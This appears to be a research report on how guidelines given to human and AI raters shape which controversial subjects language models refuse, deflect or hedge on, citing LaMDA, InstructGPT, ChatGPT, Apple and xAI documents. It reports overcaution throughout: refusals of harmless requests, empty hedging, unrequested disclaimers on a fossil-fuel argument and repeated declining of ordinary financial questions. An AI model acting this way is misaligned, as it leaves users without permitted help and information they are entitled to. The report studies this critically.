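# How instructions to avoid controversy, given to the people who rate AI answers, affect which subjects language models avoid

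## How a rater's judgment becomes a model's behaviour, and what counts as silence

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of human writing, then train it again to answer questions in ways people find useful. For much of this second stage they have relied on raters, people (usually paid) who write, compare or score answers. Raters use their own judgment, but the developer also gives them written instructions, here called rater guidelines, on which answers to prefer. Some of these guidelines tell raters to keep the model out of controversy.

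Chatbots sometimes refuse to discuss a disputed subject, or answer evasively. They may do this because developers told raters to avoid controversy, but that is a hypothesis. An instruction not to take sides on abortion is different from an instruction not to discuss it. Filters, hidden instructions added after training and national law can also produce silence. Testing the hypothesis requires an account of how a rater's judgment affects a model's behaviour, and a definition of silence precise enough to count instances of it.

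### One question on its way through training

A model that has completed only its first stage of training may not answer the question "Should abortion be legal?" and might instead list other debate topics. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", continuing the pattern.

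So the developer starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. If the guidelines tell the writers to lay out both sides, the model gets an example of laying out both sides. If they tell the writers to steer clear, it gets an example of a polite exit. (Stronger models now write most examples of this kind, according to Lambert, but someone still has to tell those models what a good answer looks like.)

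In the next step, the model produces two answers to the abortion question and a rater picks the better one. The record of such choices is called preference data. In an early Anthropic project that Lambert describes, raters marked their preference on an eight-step scale, but training reduced each mark to a win or loss. An evasive answer therefore counted the same whether the rater admired it or found it slightly less bad than the other. The winning answer can also be a poor one, since it only has to be better than the alternative. If the two answers are a refusal and a one-sided tirade, a rater whose guidelines require balance will probably choose the refusal. The data then record a preference for refusing, even though the guidelines didn't include one.

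Raters often disagree about the same pair of answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) treats combining their judgments as a separate step, after the ranking of answers and before the rest of the process. The developer needs one label per pair and must choose an aggregation rule, such as going with the majority, recording the share of raters on each side, or discarding the disputed pair.

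The labels then train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would rate an answer. The developer can use it to score answers no rater has read. It will score an answer about euthanasia using whatever patterns it learned from answers about abortion, tax returns and pasta. If it learned from one subject that raters prefer cautious answers, it may also give cautious answers higher scores on other subjects.

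The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert stresses that the reward model is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that optimizing hard against a proxy magnifies its errors. If the reward model slightly overrates caution on abortion, the trained model can become habitually cautious on the subject. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model.

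### When the rater is itself a model

By 2026, AI graders do much of this judging. These are language models that judge answers in place of human raters, usually from a written rule or specification. In 2022 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced an influential version called Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads a principle from a list and picks whichever of two answers fits it better. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) surveys several later methods that turn written principles or scoring rubrics into a training signal. Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Leading companies still treat human judgments as a competitive asset, but outsiders do not know the proportion of human to AI judgments.

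A guideline's reader may therefore be a machine. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is "written primarily for Claude", and Claude uses it to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. By contrast, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the main audience for the company's rulebook, the Model Spec, though OpenAI also trains its models toward the behaviour the rulebook describes.

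*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that language models followed a detailed specification more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to substitute their own intuition for the text. The task was sorting conversations into categories, which is quite different from choosing the better of two answers about abortion. But Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) similarly reports that two AI graders from different companies agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of political answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy. If that is right, a vague instruction to avoid controversy is riskier when an AI applies it, because several hundred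 people will interpret it in different ways, some of them sensible, while a single AI grader may apply the same interpretation to every prompt.

Models do not always follow even a clear rule. OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with its Model Spec 72% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. One reason OpenAI gives for the shortfall is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly in new situations. These percentages cover the whole Spec and do not measure compliance on disputed subjects separately.

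### Five answers to the abortion question

A model could respond to "Should abortion be legal?" in at least five ways. The wording below is invented.

| Kind of answer | Example | Silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm not able to discuss abortion." | Yes |
| Deflection | "It sounds as if this weighs on you. What brought it up?" | Yes |
| Empty hedging | "This is a complex issue, and people see it in many different ways." | Yes |
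| Balanced survey | "Supporters argue that the state may not force a woman to continue a pregnancy. Opponents argue that the fetus has a right to life. Many laws draw a line at some stage of pregnancy, and they differ over where…" | No |
| Stated opinion | "Yes, at least until the fetus could survive outside the womb, because…" | No |

A deflection changes the subject or sends the user elsewhere without admitting it, so it is easier to miss than an open refusal. For *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), researchers gave models opinions from an internet forum for unpopular views and read the replies that took no position. Some replies turned to the user's presumed feelings. GPT-5 also asked open-ended questions that led away from the opinion. Other replies, most often from Google's Gemini, restated the opinion and added that the issue was complex. In this report's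 terms, those replies are empty hedging, meaning they are so qualified that they commit to little.

The line between refusing and substituting is not always clear. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) has a category called redirection, in which the model declines the request and offers something related. Because the model declines openly, that counts here as a refusal. Some models provide the substitute without offering it first. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models turn requests down, Gemini 2.5 Pro provided alternative content in 67% of its coded non-compliant responses. The researchers found no hedging in any model's coded refusals, so a study that collects only refusals will probably miss hedged answers.

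A balanced survey of views on abortion doesn't count as silence, because the user learns what the main positions are and what reasons people give for them. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives its AI grader similar instructions. An answer with disclaimers and substantial information is typically not a refusal, but an answer that offers praise or denial instead of information is one, however long and confident it is.

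A model that is asked whether abortion *should* be legal and answers with a survey of views withholds a verdict, but it can still discuss the subject at length. Whether a chatbot ought to have a verdict on abortion is debatable, and some developers ask for discussion without one. Anthropic, for example, has trained its models on a character trait of providing information or discussing different perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". A model that answers with a survey has followed that instruction, and counting its answer as silence would make every instruction not to take sides a cause of silence by definition.

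Measures of hedging can fail to separate balanced answers from evasive ones. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a five-point scale whose top level includes answers that are "non-committal or overly balanced". The scale suits its purpose of grading answers that are supposed to argue for a position, but on an open question it could give a careful survey of views and an empty answer the same score. Scoring the behaviours separately, as Anthropic does in its own test, is safer. In that test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests, while Meta's Llama 4 acknowledged them in 31% and refused 9%.

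Omission is harder to catch than any of this. An answer that surveys the debate could present both sides' moral arguments clearly and never mention what doctors know about the safety of the procedure. Nothing in the text would reveal the gap, so finding it requires an independent idea of what the answer should have included. Each sentence could be true, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) accordingly allows for bias "even when individual facts are correct".

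*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses other models' answers to identify what a model has left out. If 80% of models attribute a crime to a political figure and one model doesn't mention it, that counts as an omission. GPT-4o had at least one omission for 9% of 310 figures. The method is ingenious, but it misses facts that most models leave out, and it tends to penalize brevity. Several of the models with high omission rates also gave shorter answers on average. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) studies only explicit refusals. That is a defensible choice, but a model that rarely refuses may still leave out a good deal of information.

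### Silence as a difference in rates

A single refusal is weak evidence of silence, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This report tries to explain topic-level silence, which means that a model refuses, deflects or gives empty hedges markedly more often on one subject than on others, when the requests are of the same kind and carry similar risk. With this definition, nobody has to decide beforehand which topics are "sensitive", a label that can come from a guideline, a rater or the model's own behaviour.

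In an example with invented figures, one model receives 200 requests on each of three subjects. The wording is the same for all three apart from the subject. The requests ask whether it should be legal, what the main arguments are and what the research shows.

| Subject | Refusal | Deflection | Empty hedging | All silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 4% | 9% | 22% | 35% |
| Gun ownership | 2% | 3% | 7% | 12% |
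| Sunday trading | 1% | 2% | 6% | 9% |

There were eight refusals on abortion and two on Sunday trading, a difference that could be due to chance. With all three behaviours counted, the totals are 70 and 18, and chance is no longer a serious explanation.

Most existing tests of political bias were built for purposes other than measuring which topics a model avoids. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair contains requests for help written from opposing political viewpoints. This works well for finding whether a model favours a side, but poorly for finding a topic on which it brushes off both sides equally, particularly since the published scores are averages over all topics. An overall refusal rate of 5% could mean 5% on every topic, or 50% on a tenth of the topics and none on the rest. OpenAI counts unjustified political refusals as a separate form of bias, which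 helps, but its set has only five questions per topic, too few to estimate a rate unless a tester runs each question many times.

The definition includes the words "similar risk" to exclude refusals of dangerous help. A request for the home addresses of doctors at an abortion clinic touches on abortion, but a model that refuses it has not gone silent on the subject. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user can override and which cover things like help with making a bomb, from defaults that users can change. Over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, falls between these. Lambert recalls that Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" processes on a computer server, a failure that concerned a word rather than a topic. But a subject whose ordinary vocabulary includes killing could collect many such refusals and appear to have been deliberately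 placed off limits, so a careful comparison also has to use requests with similarly alarming words.

### Three routes from raters to silence

The most direct way for rating guidelines to make a model avoid a subject is through their wording. They might reward avoidance outright, or raters might read "do not take sides" as "do not discuss". Published and leaked guidelines show what raters were told. Experiments that train the same model on ratings made under different instructions can show whether the wording changes behaviour. Comparing models before and after a developer rewrites its rules gives a rougher check under real conditions.

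Silence could also come from how developers settle disagreement between raters, even if the guidelines never mention controversy. Suppose raters split sharply over a frank answer about abortion but all find a bland one tolerable. Under some rules for combining ratings, the bland answer wins, though it may be nobody's favourite. If the developer discards disputed pairs, disputed subjects become rarer in the data. The evidence on this comes from studies of how much raters disagree and about what, the mathematics of combining judgments, and audits of the preference datasets that developers have released.

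Even without instructions to avoid controversy, raters drawn largely from one country or class may find the same subjects awkward and mark down frank answers. Coyne points out that the right pool depends on what raters are for. If their job is to extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, the developer will choose people likely to reproduce that judgment and can treat dissent as noise. A developer that wants raters to represent the public needs a representative sample, and their disagreements are part of the data it wants. Surveys of rater pools and experiments that train models on the judgments of different groups both provide evidence about this route.

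Lambert notes that it is an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. The more they follow their own values, the more it matters who the raters are and the less the guidelines matter. Lambert also observes that outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions its raters received, because companies keep that part of the process private. Researchers have mostly had to study either the guidelines or the model, without access to both.

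## What rater guidelines say about controversial subjects

Developers seldom publish the instructions they give to raters. Google and OpenAI have each released some of theirs, and journalists have reported on confidential documents from Apple and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Most of these documents date from 2022 to 2025, when people did more of the rating than they do now. A developer can give raters four types of instruction about controversy: to reward answers that take no side, to reward answers that describe several views, to treat certain subjects as sensitive, or to reward answers that decline the request.

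These instructions differ greatly in how much they let a model leave unsaid, as the five kinds of answer to "Should abortion be legal?" show.

| Instruction to the rater | Answers that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Take no side | Refusal, deflection, empty hedge, balanced survey |
| Describe several views | Balanced survey |
| Treat abortion as sensitive | Depends on what the rater thinks care requires |
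| Decline | Refusal, perhaps deflection |

An instruction to take no side allows a model either to survey the different views or to refuse to answer, whereas an instruction to decline requires a refusal. A rater who has only the first instruction has no reason to prefer the survey to the refusal, and so has to choose using another rule in the guidelines or personal taste. The rules about length, helpfulness and harm can therefore matter as much as the rule about controversy.

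### Google's rule against contentious opinions

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of conversational models that Google trained partly on crowdworkers' judgments, and reproduces the safety objectives the crowdworkers applied. One was to avoid misinformation that creates a risk of harm, along with "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement".

Misinformation and contentious opinions are different faults. Whether a claim about vaccines is false doesn't depend on who reads it, but an opinion about abortion causes disagreement only because readers differ, and the rater has to guess how strongly they will object.

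Under the same objective, raters had to mark down anything that a reader could interpret as a position for or against a candidate or party. This could include answers that took no position. For instance, a party's supporters might read an accurate report of its voting record on abortion as an attack.

The wording on elections is stricter still, and of all the published wording it comes closest to forbidding discussion of a subject rather than only forbidding taking sides. Google included claims about the integrity of the electoral process among the things to avoid, with an exception for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Suppose a user asks whether fraud decided an election that was in fact fair. Answering yes would break another of Google's rules, against contradicting well-established expert consensus. Answering no would be accurate, but it would still be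 a claim about the integrity of the electoral process, and the exception covers only principles. A rater who applied the wording literally could pass only answers that avoided the question. Google probably did not intend this, and raters may well have used their common sense.

Three raters judged each reply, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each objective. The reply counted as safe only if at least two of the three chose "no" on every objective, so "maybe" had the same effect as "yes". An answer about abortion could therefore still count as safe if one rater chose "yes" on an objective, but not if two chose "maybe".

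An empty hedge such as "This is a complex issue" can easily pass such a test, because it harms nobody, insults nobody and expresses no opinion. Google guarded against such replies by also asking raters whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and by telling them to mark a reply as not specific if it seemed at all generic. Thoppilan and colleagues knew this was necessary because a program with only two stock replies, "I don't know" for questions and "Ok" for anything else, gets 70% for sensibleness.

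But safety came first. LaMDA drafts several replies and discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by a quality score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Here P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would give the reply that label. With invented figures, an empty hedge might score 3 × 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 3.0, and a good survey of the abortion debate 3 × 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 4.2. The survey would rank well above the hedge, but its quality has no effect if the safety filter removes it before the ranking.

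The 116 people who made the safety judgments all lived in the United States. 46% described themselves as women, 41% as white, 27% as Black, 15% as Hispanic and 11% as Asian. About a third were between 25 and 34, and 77% had a college degree. The published tables also cover sexual orientation and disability, but not politics, the trait most relevant to judging whether an answer favours a party. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters, so we don't know whether Republicans and Democrats applied the party rule differently.

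### InstructGPT: opinions noted, evasion discouraged

OpenAI took a lighter approach with InstructGPT in the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) includes excerpts from the rater instructions. The excerpts define helpful, truthful and harmless answers at some length and contain no rule against opinions. Raters ticked one box if an answer expressed an opinion and another if it expressed a moral judgment, but OpenAI collected this information separately from the ranking.

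One of OpenAI's examples even discourages evasion on a politically charged question. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she never did, rather than reply that the matter is unclear.

The advice on borderline cases may have had the opposite effect. OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. Most people have never heard a customer assistant discuss abortion and wouldn't expect one to. A rater who took the comparison seriously could easily prefer an answer that politely avoided the subject, although the instructions don't mention such answers.

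This may not have affected training much. The excerpts come from the instructions for testing the finished models, when OpenAI wanted raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. While collecting the training data, it told them to put helpfulness first, so an unhelpful refusal should have done badly.

### ChatGPT and the "culture war"

The most informative document on controversy is the set of guidelines, dated July 2022, that OpenAI wrote for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI released part of it in February 2023, after conservative commentators had accused the chatbot of liberal bias. The accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of OpenAI's broader guidance to raters. On its own, that instruction would give raters no reason to rank a refusal above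 or below a balanced survey of views.

OpenAI's guidelines for raters have a section on "culture war" topics. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reports that OpenAI listed abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights, and cultural conflicts over values, morality and lifestyle. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the advice on handling these topics. The model should not take a side or judge a group as good or bad. It should offer to describe the viewpoints of people and movements, much as the rules for writing from a neutral point of view require. Where possible, it should break a politically loaded question into simpler questions of fact.

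The model should also generally write an argument for a position when a user asks for one, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and the model was to supply it "without qualifiers". By inflammatory or dangerous, OpenAI meant promoting things that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. The model could not argue for these in its own voice, but it could describe the arguments that historical figures and movements had made.

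In this document, the company asks ChatGPT to write one-sided political arguments without disclaimers, so it clearly did not want the chatbot to stay out of politics. If the document is to blame for ChatGPT's evasions, either raters misapplied it or the model learned something other than what they taught.

The wording leaves some room for deflection. A model can follow the letter of the instruction by offering to describe viewpoints without describing any, as in "This is a contested subject. Would you like me to outline some of the arguments?" Breaking up a loaded question can also lead to deflection. A model might replace "Should abortion be legal?" with "What does the law currently say about abortion?", which is a different question with a factual answer, and answer only that.

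How raters apply the exception for dangerous arguments also depends on their own values. A rater who regards abortion as mass killing could in good faith treat an argument for it like an argument for genocide. OpenAI clearly did not intend this, since the section names abortion as an ordinary culture-war subject, but the wording of the exception alone does not rule it out.

A rule to describe several views causes a different problem when the evidence favours one of them. The Verge asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT should present the discredited view that climate change is part of a natural cycle merely because a vocal minority believes it. xAI seems to have considered this problem. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that the company's documents for its "tutors", the people who rate its Grok chatbot's answers, warned against false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally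 well supported when they are not. Tutors who follow the warning have a reason to mark down some answers that give several views equal weight. A direct answer is better in those cases, so the warning gives tutors no reason to favour answers that avoid the question.

### Who decides what is sensitive

Google told the people who held test conversations with LaMDA to use their own judgment about which topics were sensitive. It asked them for some conversations on ordinary subjects, some that tried to provoke unsafe replies, and some on a sensitive topic. It defined a sensitive topic as one that the participant considered "controversial, polarizing, inappropriate, or otherwise uncomfortable".

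The label did not discourage discussion here, since Google wanted LaMDA to talk about awkward subjects so that raters could judge how it did. The weakness is that only the participants' discomfort counted. They were a mix of Google employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States. In the group's demographic figures, 56% were between 25 and 34 and 91% had a degree. None were 65 or older, so subjects that mainly trouble people of that age may never have come up.

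To choose raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers looked for people who agreed with them about what was sensitive. They flagged sensitive speech in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether because it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. Candidates flagged the same material, and the researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels. Candidates also ranked several answers to the same prompt, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers marked the written replies out of seven and wanted an average of six. They did not apply these cutoffs rigidly, and their final choice of about 40 contractors was partly subjective.

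This procedure grouped political speech with toxic speech. A candidate who saw nothing sensitive in an ordinary political argument would have scored lower, so OpenAI may have selected a team that was unusually likely to see political speech as sensitive.

There is little evidence of a large effect, however. The writing test required nuance, so a bare refusal would presumably have scored badly. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did. But that comparison covers requests of every kind, and nearly half of OpenAI's prompts asked for a piece of text, so it is only weak evidence that the effect on political answers was small.

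Apple's rater guidelines list specific sensitive subjects. In September 2025, Politico reported on two versions of the guidelines, which about 200 raters in Barcelona, working for the contractor Transperfect, used to judge Apple's models. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarizes the findings. The older version, used from 2024 to early 2025, already listed LGBTQ+ rights, gun control and disputed territories as sensitive. In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Apple added vaccines, elections, diversity policies, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan. Politico also found that the newer version no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism".

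AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* is much more sceptical of the story. It reports that Apple replaced a section defining intolerance and a mention of systemic racism with a note that discrimination is harmful. Mentions of Trump rose from 3 to 11, but according to 9to5Mac, the guidance on how the model should behave towards him stayed the same.

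Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false" and said it regularly updates its topics. It did not deny the specific changes. Transperfect's president, Phil Shawe, also called the claims false, without specifying which ones, and said none of the more than 70 updates in the past year had changed any policy.

Whether models avoid a subject like vaccines depends more on how raters respond when told it is now sensitive than on whether Apple was trying to please Trump. AppleInsider takes the label to mean that the model should respond with more consideration, context and evidence. If so, the list is meant to produce fuller answers. Neither article quotes an instruction to prefer refusals. The list could still encourage them if raters conclude that mistakes on listed subjects are especially serious and that a bland answer is safest, but that is a guess about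 how contract workers behave, and reading the guidelines can't confirm it.

Search Engine Land obtained another Apple document, a confidential 170-page guide to ranking answers dated 27 January, which suggests a less obvious pressure to avoid controversial subjects. Raters using it scored replies on truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall user satisfaction. A polite one-line refusal is more concise than even a one-paragraph survey of the abortion debate, so a preference for concise answers favours the refusal when the other scores are close. Raters first assessed the user's request, including whether it was appropriate. In projects that let raters skip a request at this stage, a subject can drop out of the data before anyone compares answers.

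xAI's list had a narrower purpose. According to Business Insider, the company named subjects that Grok should avoid unless prompted. Someone who asks about a listed subject has prompted it, so the instruction gives tutors no reason to reward a refusal. It could lead to omissions, though. If immigration were on such a list, a user who asked why rents had risen might get an answer that left immigration out, whether or not it was relevant.

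### Instructions to decline

Most instructions to decline requests are about dangerous, abusive or illegal ones. OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT listed hate speech, harassment, the glorification of violence, incitement to self-harm and sexual content. They also listed "content attempting to influence the political process", which is harder to separate from ordinary political discussion.

Suppose a user wants an argument for a ballot measure on abortion, a week before the vote. The model should write it under the culture-war section, because the request is neither inflammatory nor dangerous as OpenAI uses those terms, but should decline under the list of inappropriate content, because the argument is an attempt to influence a vote. A rater can therefore cite a rule to justify preferring either response.

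Google's instructions for LaMDA went further, covering subjects that few people would call controversial. The content to avoid included health and safety claims, such as advice about medical issues, drugs and hospitals. It also included financial advice on investments, taxes, retirement planning, loans, banking and insurance. Google did not limit either item to bad advice, so a rater who followed the instructions would mark down a sound explanation of how to treat a burn.

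LaMDA's behaviour fits this rule in one sample conversation. The model gives the current price of Ford shares, but when the user asks whether to buy, it suggests a financial adviser and then repeatedly declines to answer. Thoppilan and colleagues present the exchange as an example of the effect of safety training. LaMDA's behaviour fits the rule less well when a user asks which essential oils to take for a kidney infection. It recommends a doctor but adds that oils could soothe the infection without curing it. Even so, the written guidelines support avoiding tax advice more strongly than avoiding abortion. Developers can make a model avoid a subject because they fear harm or liability, without considering whether it is controversial.

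OpenAI put off training InstructGPT to refuse requests, which Ouyang and colleagues were considering for later work. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had already warned that a model trained to refuse might over-generalize and refuse innocuous requests.

### From the written rule to the model

Raters also get instructions outside the written guidelines. OpenAI held weekly meetings with ChatGPT's raters to answer questions and clarify its guidance, and the InstructGPT researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. If a rater asked whether it was acceptable for the model to refuse to discuss abortion, the answer could have mattered more than anything in the written guidelines.

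Raters can also understand the same text differently without noticing. In a survey of InstructGPT's raters, all 19 who responded agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Yet the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Some dataset builders avoid this problem by asking raters for their own opinion, which leaves less to misread. The journalist Kopytoff, who had the ChatGPT guidelines, summarized their goal as avoiding anything controversial or giving facts in place of opinion, but the culture-war section does not call for avoiding controversy. A rater working to a quota might misread the guidelines in the same way.

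The documents also give little information about how many judgments a rule affected. Google is a partial exception, having reported that 1,260 of the 48,348 replies its raters labelled, or 2.6%, received the label for misinformation. If that label also covers contentious opinions, as the wording of the objective suggests, the rule against opinions can account for at most 2.6% of the labelled replies. Even a small number of labels can affect much more text, because Google used classifiers trained on raters' judgments of safety and quality to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000, and then trained LaMDA on what remained.

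In the InstructGPT research, answers that expressed an opinion or a moral judgment were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models. No comparable figures exist for ChatGPT's culture-war section or Apple's sensitive subjects. The Barcelona ratings may not have been used to train any model. 9to5Mac describes such work as a source of training feedback, but Apple says it trains its own models and uses outside vendors to evaluate them.

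Rater guidelines also change, so a model that learns from a year of ratings may learn from many editions of the rules. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 of Apple's ranking guide to September 2024 and version 3.2 to November, and version 3.3 followed in January. OpenAI updated its July 2022 guidelines in December, after ChatGPT's launch, so the fossil-fuel example may have been a correction to a refusal that users had already encountered, not a rule that the first ChatGPT had learned and broken. OpenAI later announced that it intended to use its Model Spec as guidance for raters.

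ChatGPT did not reliably follow OpenAI's guidelines. The Verge notes that right-wing outlets had criticized it for refusing to argue for more fossil fuels, a request the guidelines approved. Boucher (2023), in *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave*, tried the request the day after OpenAI published the guidelines. ChatGPT offered some arguments, but it opened by explaining that it could not take a position on a controversial issue and closed with a warning about pollution and climate change. One blogger's single attempt can't show how often this happened, but the opening suggests that the model applied a rule about its own opinions to a request for someone else's argument. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it should not.

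When a user asked LaMDA whether two men should be allowed to marry, the trained model answered that they should, with the same federal rights as other couples. Many Americans would dispute that, so under Google's rule a rater should have marked the answer down. When a user suspected that the government was working against them, LaMDA deflected by asking why they thought so. The researchers selected these examples, which don't show how often LaMDA took a side or deflected.

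Ouyang and colleagues draw the most direct link between an instruction to raters and evasive answers. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspected that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward humility about what the model knew, so raters may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not train a second model without the instruction to see whether the hedging went away.

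## Who the raters are and where they disagree

Two people can follow the same guidelines and still disagree about the same answers. If their differences are random, they should largely cancel out in a big enough pool. But they won't if the developer recruits mainly from one group, as Google did with its American raters for LaMDA, and that group consistently prefers more cautious answers. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need several people's judgments of the same answers and some information about the raters.

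### How often raters disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two public datasets whose builders had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores into preferences for 12,000 pairs, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

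A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them had called a tie or had only a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer was significantly preferred by at least one rater. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, MultiPref scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.39. The first published version of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed examples, so anyone who trained a model on that version saw less disagreement than there had been among the raters.

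The researchers read samples of the disagreements by hand and found four broad causes: unclear requests, different tastes in style, refusals, and errors that some raters noticed or minded more than others. Most of the disagreement had nothing to do with controversy. Length was the most common single cause, contributing to 38% of the disagreements they read in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, sometimes alongside other causes. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, for instance, raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Disputes over length can still affect which subjects models avoid, because evasive answers tend to be short.

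Refusals caused a fair amount of disagreement in MultiPref and very little in HelpSteer2. The most common kind in MultiPref, at 20%, was between two answers that the researchers classed as refusals. They labelled only 5% as disputes between complying and refusing, but a separate safety category, at 16%, includes similar choices. In the example given for that category, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer says there are none while the other lists some. In HelpSteer2, none of these categories exceeded 4%. The samples were small, and the rates probably depend on which requests a dataset contains.

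"Refusal" also has a broad meaning here. In the example of two competing refusals, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, have the capacity for both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and rejected the premise. Neither openly declined to answer, and the second addressed the question quite directly. Raters disagreed about how to answer a loaded question, not about whether to discuss ethnicity. Another example, a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, is closer to the problem of models avoiding subjects. One answer refused, the other took up the request enthusiastically, and raters split. Whether a model learns to refuse such a request can depend on how the developer turns that split into a label.

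### Which groups see more harm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed but not who the raters were. For text, the most detailed evidence about who disagrees comes from DICES, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke Google's LaMDA into giving bad answers. In one, a tester suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the tester got back. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged this unsafe and 35 safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, though these are small groups.

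Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 such conversations by 252 people in the United States and India. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation by answering 16 to 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and other safety rules. If a rater answered "unsafe" to any question, their overall verdict was unsafe.

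The researchers used a Bayesian multilevel model, a statistical method that assigns each rater a level of strictness and each conversation a level of risk, then estimates how much traits such as race and age add. They report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a worse safety rating are twice those in the comparison group, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The figures below come from the version of the model that treats each trait separately.

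| Raters | Compared with | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | 3.1 | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| Indigenous | White | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| Latine | White | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| Black | White | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| East Asian | White | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Women | Men | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| A person one standard deviation stricter than average | The average person | 2.5 | 2.3 to 2.7 |

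Homan and colleagues conclude that race matters mainly in combination with other traits. It may also matter by itself for three groups, since the paper's intervals for South Asian, Indigenous and East Asian raters exclude 1. But only ten raters were Indigenous, and the South Asian result may partly reflect the difference between living in India and living in the United States, because the model had no term for country. The age difference is more robust, since younger raters flagged more conversations in every version of the model.

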